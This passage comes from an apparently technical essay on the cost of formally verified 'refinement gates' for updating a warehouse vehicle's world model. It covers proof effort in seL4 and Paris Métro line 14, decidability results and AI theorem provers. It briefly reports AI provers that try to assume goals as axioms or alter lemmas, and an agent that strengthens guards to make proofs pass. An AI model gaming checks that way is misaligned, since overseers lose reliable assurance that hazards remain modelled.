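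A reviewer who sees "clear: was 12.5 m, now 8 m" on its own line may well ask why, but could easily miss the same change among several hundred altered guards. Separate approval works best when the relation is short, which is another reason to certify a small model of gaps and braking rates and leave large networks outside the proof. A reviewer could check very little of a learned relation with a million parameters, so the gate would have to rely on fixed observables and test updates instead.

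Approval also has to cover how the quantities are measured. Suppose no formula changes and the relation still reads d ≥ 12.5, but d is now measured from a new sensor 1 m behind the front bumper. At d = 12.5, the vehicle has only 11.5 m in which to stop, and with the weakest braking it hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s.

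## What does a refinement gate cost?

Approving relations, running test updates and writing proofs all take people's time. Industrial software projects have recorded how much work refinement proofs take, and AI systems have recently begun to do a large part of it. A gate also affects the system's operation by delaying updates to the model that determines which actions the system may take. An over-cautious model reduces the number of deliveries, and a model known to be wrong can cause accidents while somebody looks for the proof needed to replace it.

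### Two software projects

The developers of Paris Métro line 14, a driverless line, used the B method for its safety-critical software and finished in 1998. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, the project produced 86,000 lines of Ada code and 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved 91.9% of the obligations automatically. People guided the proofs of the other 8.1%, about 2,250 obligations, in 7.1 person-months, or roughly 16 proofs per person per day at 20 working days a month. In another B project, with about 100,000 lines of B, tools proved 83% of the 23,000 obligations. Its developers also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover. They had to prove about 450 of these by hand, since a false rule could make false obligations provable.

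The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware, took far more work. Its developers used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that the C code refines an abstract specification. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and the proof at roughly 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, counts about 25 person-years including design and implementation. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, many of which later projects could reuse. The developers expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take 6 person-years.

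Even excluding the tools, seL4 took more than 100 times as much proof work per line of code as line 14. The comparison is unfair to seL4 because the line 14 figure covers only interactive proving, not the time people spent on models and invariants. The seL4 team also had to reason about C code that manipulates memory directly, whereas B developers write programs in a restricted language designed for proof. A world model made of explicit events is probably closer to line 14.

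Most of the seL4 work went into proving invariants, which are properties of the kernel's data that are always true. The first of the two refinement steps took 8 person-years, of which only about a fifth went into comparing the two descriptions and the rest into invariants.

### Proving again after a change

The seL4 developers rerun all their proofs automatically after each change, which shows them which parts no longer work. They have published rough figures for repairing those parts:

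| Change to the kernel | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| A new system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under 1 week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 year |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much work it takes to repair the proof. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the kernel's code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel creates a reply capability whenever such a message arrives, but many invariants relied on the tight restrictions under which it had previously created and deleted permissions. The forklift correction to the warehouse model could be similar. It adds only 5 m to the stopping distance,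 but it removes the assumption that obstacles stand still, and every proof about braking depends on that assumption.

In one respect, a gate should take less effort than these figures indicate, because it compares a new world model with the previous one, and the two usually share most of their events and invariants. If the abstraction relation matches each state with itself, the unchanged events need almost no new work.

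Other differences, however, suggest that a refinement gate would take more work for a world model. The seL4 developers remarked that once a kernel has a proof, it no longer needs one common kind of change, fixes to implementation errors. World models will still need corrections however many proofs they have. The developers could also change both specifications they were comparing. During the first refinement step they made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the more detailed one, about half of them just to make the proof easier. Modellers who did the same to a world model would be leaving out facts, as the Mondex team did.

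The published figures also come mostly from projects that succeeded. A team that set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets several operating systems share one computer, gave up the full proof and demonstrated its techniques on a small idealised version. So the software record supports a rough estimate of days for a local change and months or years for a change of concepts. It provides little evidence about models with probabilities or continuous motion, which neither line 14 nor seL4 had to handle.

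### How hard is the comparison for a computer?

When both models are finite, a program can search for a refinement without human help. Simulation is the easiest relation to check. The program starts with every pair of a new state and an old state that have the same labels. It deletes any pair in which the new state has a step that the old state cannot match using the remaining pairs, and repeats this until nothing changes. The refinement holds if every initial state of the new model is still paired with an initial state of the old one. Each pass deletes at least one pair or ends the search, so the running time is polynomial in the sizes of the models.

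Trace inclusion accepts more updates than simulation because it requires only that the old model allow every sequence of events that the new one allows. Suppose that in the old model, whether the first obstruction will be a pallet or a person is fixed at the start of a shift, with no visible sign. In the new model, it isn't fixed until the obstruction appears. Both models allow the same sequences, so trace inclusion holds. Simulation fails because, once the shift has started, each old state allows only one kind of first obstruction, while the new state allows either.

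To check trace inclusion, a program has to keep track of the set of states the old model could be in after the events so far. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. If the events always determine the old model's state, there is only one state to track, and checking inclusion is as easy as checking simulation.

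Comparing whole runs is even harder when probabilities are involved. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* identifies which cases an algorithm can decide. In the table, "decision process" means a Markov decision process, and a Markov chain is a decision process with no open choices. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, and a pure strategy involves no random choices.

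| New model | Old model | Can an algorithm decide refinement? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | Markov chain | Yes, in polynomial time |
| Decision process | Markov chain | Yes, in polynomial time |
| Markov chain | Decision process | No |
| Decision process | Decision process | No |
| Markov chain | Decision process, memoryless strategies | Yes, in polynomial space, but NP-hard |
| Markov chain | Decision process, pure memoryless strategies | Yes, but NP-complete |
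| Decision process, pure memoryless strategies | Decision process, pure memoryless strategies | Yes, but harder still (Π₂ᵖ-complete) |

Whether two decision processes refine *each other* is also undecidable in general. The undecidable cases would often come up at a gate, because a carefully built old model leaves choices open. The check is easy when the old model is a Markov chain, but that case is of little use, because the new model must then give every sequence exactly the same probability as the old one.

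The undecidability proof uses probabilistic automata, which are machines that accept each input word with some probability. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine accepts every word with probability at least ½. The proof turns each machine into an old model that a fixed Markov chain refines exactly when the machine accepts every word with at least that probability.

A gate based on trace refinement would reject some true refinements forever, however good the prover, because no set of sound proof rules can prove them all. If a refinement does not hold, a program that tries one word after another will eventually find a counterexample. If every true refinement had a machine-checkable proof, a second program could search for that proof, and running both programs would decide the problem, which is impossible.

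When the new model is a Markov chain, allowing the old model only memoryless strategies makes the test stricter but still safe. The test can then reject a good update, because the matching strategy may need to remember earlier events. Allowing only memoryless strategies in the new model as well is unsafe, because the environment might react to the past in ways the test did not cover. For most purposes, probabilistic simulation is the better choice. Standard algorithms check it in polynomial time on finite models, and comparing two interval models with the same states is easier still.

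"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables with ten possible values each give a million states, and a search for a simulation between two models of that size starts with up to 10¹² pairs of states. The task is much easier if the proposer supplies the abstraction relation, because the program then only has to check the new model's steps against it. For trace inclusion, the program may have to consider sets of states, and a million states have 2^1,000,000 possible sets. In the undecidable cases, no computable function of the models' sizes bounds the length of the shortest counterexample.

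A proof about formulas doesn't have to list the states. One line showing that d ≥ 15 implies d ≥ 12.5 covers every distance. The number of obligations depends on the model's description, so a model with 20 events and 30 invariants has 600 invariant-preservation obligations, however many states it has. Some of these may be impossible for any automatic prover to settle, because no algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers. But the gate only has to check a proof that somebody else has found.

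### The price of caution

Under a cautious model, the system can't take some useful actions. Suppose the warehouse vehicle can see only 12.5 m ahead in a certain aisle. Its highest safe speed is √(2 × b × 12.5), where b is the weakest braking deceleration possible in the model. If b is 4 m/s², the limit is 10 m/s. If a wet-floor report lowers b to 2.5 m/s², the limit falls to 7.9 m/s and each trip along the aisle takes 26% longer.

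Guaranteed limits can be much worse than any observed result. The seL4 developers calculated that the kernel would respond to a hardware interrupt within 481 microseconds, while the longest delay they measured was 95. The processor's documentation gave only a range of running times for many instructions, so the developers had to assume the slowest. An engineer who needed a guaranteed response within 200 microseconds could not have used the kernel, even if it would always have met that deadline.

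This caution tends to accumulate under the procedure of widening before narrowing, because adding a hazard takes less evidence than removing one. Operators can calculate when the evidence for removing a hazard is worth gathering. Suppose ten vehicles each work 16 hours a day, and the lower speed limit on all their trips cuts their output by about 21%, or 33 vehicle-hours a day. If 3,000 braking tests at five minutes each would justify restoring the old limit, the tests would take 250 vehicle-hours, and the fleet would recover that time within about eight days of restoring the limit.

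### The price of waiting

Suppose engineers discover an oily patch and propose a wider braking model with a slower controller. An ordinary refinement gate would reject this update, but a different gate could require a proof that the old model refines the new one, along with a new certificate. Until both are ready, the old controller keeps running on a model the engineers know is wrong.

Let h₀ be the expected number of collisions per day under the old controller, h₁ the number under a correct update, and T the days spent on the proofs. Let q be the probability that the update contains an error the proofs would catch, k the extra collisions per day that such an error causes, and D the days until somebody notices it. Then

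collisions from waiting = T(h₀ − h₁)

collisions the proofs prevent = q × k × D

Suppose h₀ is 0.02 and h₁ is 0.002, so waiting ten days for the proofs adds 0.18 expected collisions. If q is 5%, k is 0.1 and D is 20 days, the proofs prevent 0.1 expected collisions, so the operators would do better to install the update at once and prove it afterwards. The two risks are equal if the proofs take about five and a half days. If the proofs take an hour, waiting adds less than 0.001 expected collisions.

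Operators can also slow the vehicles down while they wait for the proof. If this halves deliveries for ten days and makes collisions as rare as under the corrected model, they lose five days' output and avoid 0.18 collisions on average. Skipping the proof is harder to justify for a narrowing update, because the old model is merely too cautious and waiting reduces deliveries without adding collisions.

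Nobody seems to have measured q for world models. Software offers some evidence that it could be high. Student projects and work on a second version of seL4 had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were typing errors, or places that somebody had forgotten to update when the specification changed. Such errors could easily occur in a large world model. But q should include only errors that the proofs can catch, so a mistaken measurement of the oily patch would not count.

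### Can AI systems write the proofs?

AI systems have become much better at proving statements that people have already written down. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The theorem prover Coq checked each attempt and reported which step failed, and the agent could try up to thirty times. Their software, Aria, rejected attempts that left a gap in the proof, assumed the goal as an axiom, or dropped or altered a lemma.

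Aria's main test was Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory, where a single lemma can take an expert days to prove. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. Other AI systems for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own tests.

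These results probably overstate how well the agent would do on a new world model. People have been publishing Iris proofs for about a decade, so Opus 4.7 may have seen many of them in training. Aria also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the Lean prover. This is a somewhat better test, though Coq versions of those lemmas existed.

Small models perform worse but can run on a company's own computers. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on explanations of existing seL4 proof steps, excluding the proofs of the test theorems. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems.

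*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a refinement gate. The agent reads requirements in ordinary language, writes a chain of Event-B models, and repairs the models and proofs until the proof obligations hold or it runs out of attempts. Using an August 2025 version of GPT-5, it built 27 systems with an average of 182 obligations each. It took 74 minutes and 1.7 million tokens per system, and proved 97.86% of the obligations in the final models.

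Event-B Agent did less well on the obligations for refinement itself, proving 92.56% overall and 82.13% for the most complex systems. When Wang and colleagues removed the rules that suggest repairs, the figure for complex systems fell to 46.53%. A gate needs every obligation to be proved, and a rate of 97.86% leaves about four of 182 unproved. Newer models would probably do better, but a gate should not let them do everything Event-B Agent does. One of its repairs strengthens a guard so that a failing obligation can be proved, which can remove a hazard from a world model.

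### What stays expensive

If proofs become easy to produce, most of the remaining work will be deciding what to prove. The seL4 developers spent about 4 person-months writing the abstract specification and 11 person-years on the models and proofs specific to the kernel. If AI systems cut those 11 person-years by a factor of 100, the models and proofs would take about six person-weeks, less than the specification. ARIA made a similar judgement when it moved money from machine learning to tools.

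Automatic checks are a poor substitute for reading the definitions. Wang and colleagues asked an earlier system, PAT-Agent, to model a program that finds the smallest value of a function. An automatic search of the model's states found no errors, but the model worked only if the smallest value was 3. Someone who understood the task had to notice this. The 12.5 m threshold in the warehouse likewise needs to be checked by someone who understands the task.

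Gathering evidence about the world also won't speed up as much as proving will. An AI system might prove in a minute that a model with stronger braking refines the old one, but the 3,000 braking tests would still take 250 hours. The system could help by choosing the most informative tests or finding old logs that already contain the needed evidence, though somebody would still have to judge whether those logs represent the floor as it is now.

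Making proofs easier to produce may increase the total work, because it also makes updates easier to propose. If reviewers need half an hour to approve a changed relation, and an AI system proposes 50 of these changes a day, each day's changes take 25 hours to review. Updates then wait for reviewers instead of proofs, and the waiting time T in the calculation hardly falls. Operators can shorten the queue by sending reviewers only the updates that change a relation or definition, or that remove behaviours a specification depends on. If an update only adds behaviours and doesn't change the relation, machines can do nearly all the checking once somebody has confirmed the measurement that prompted it.
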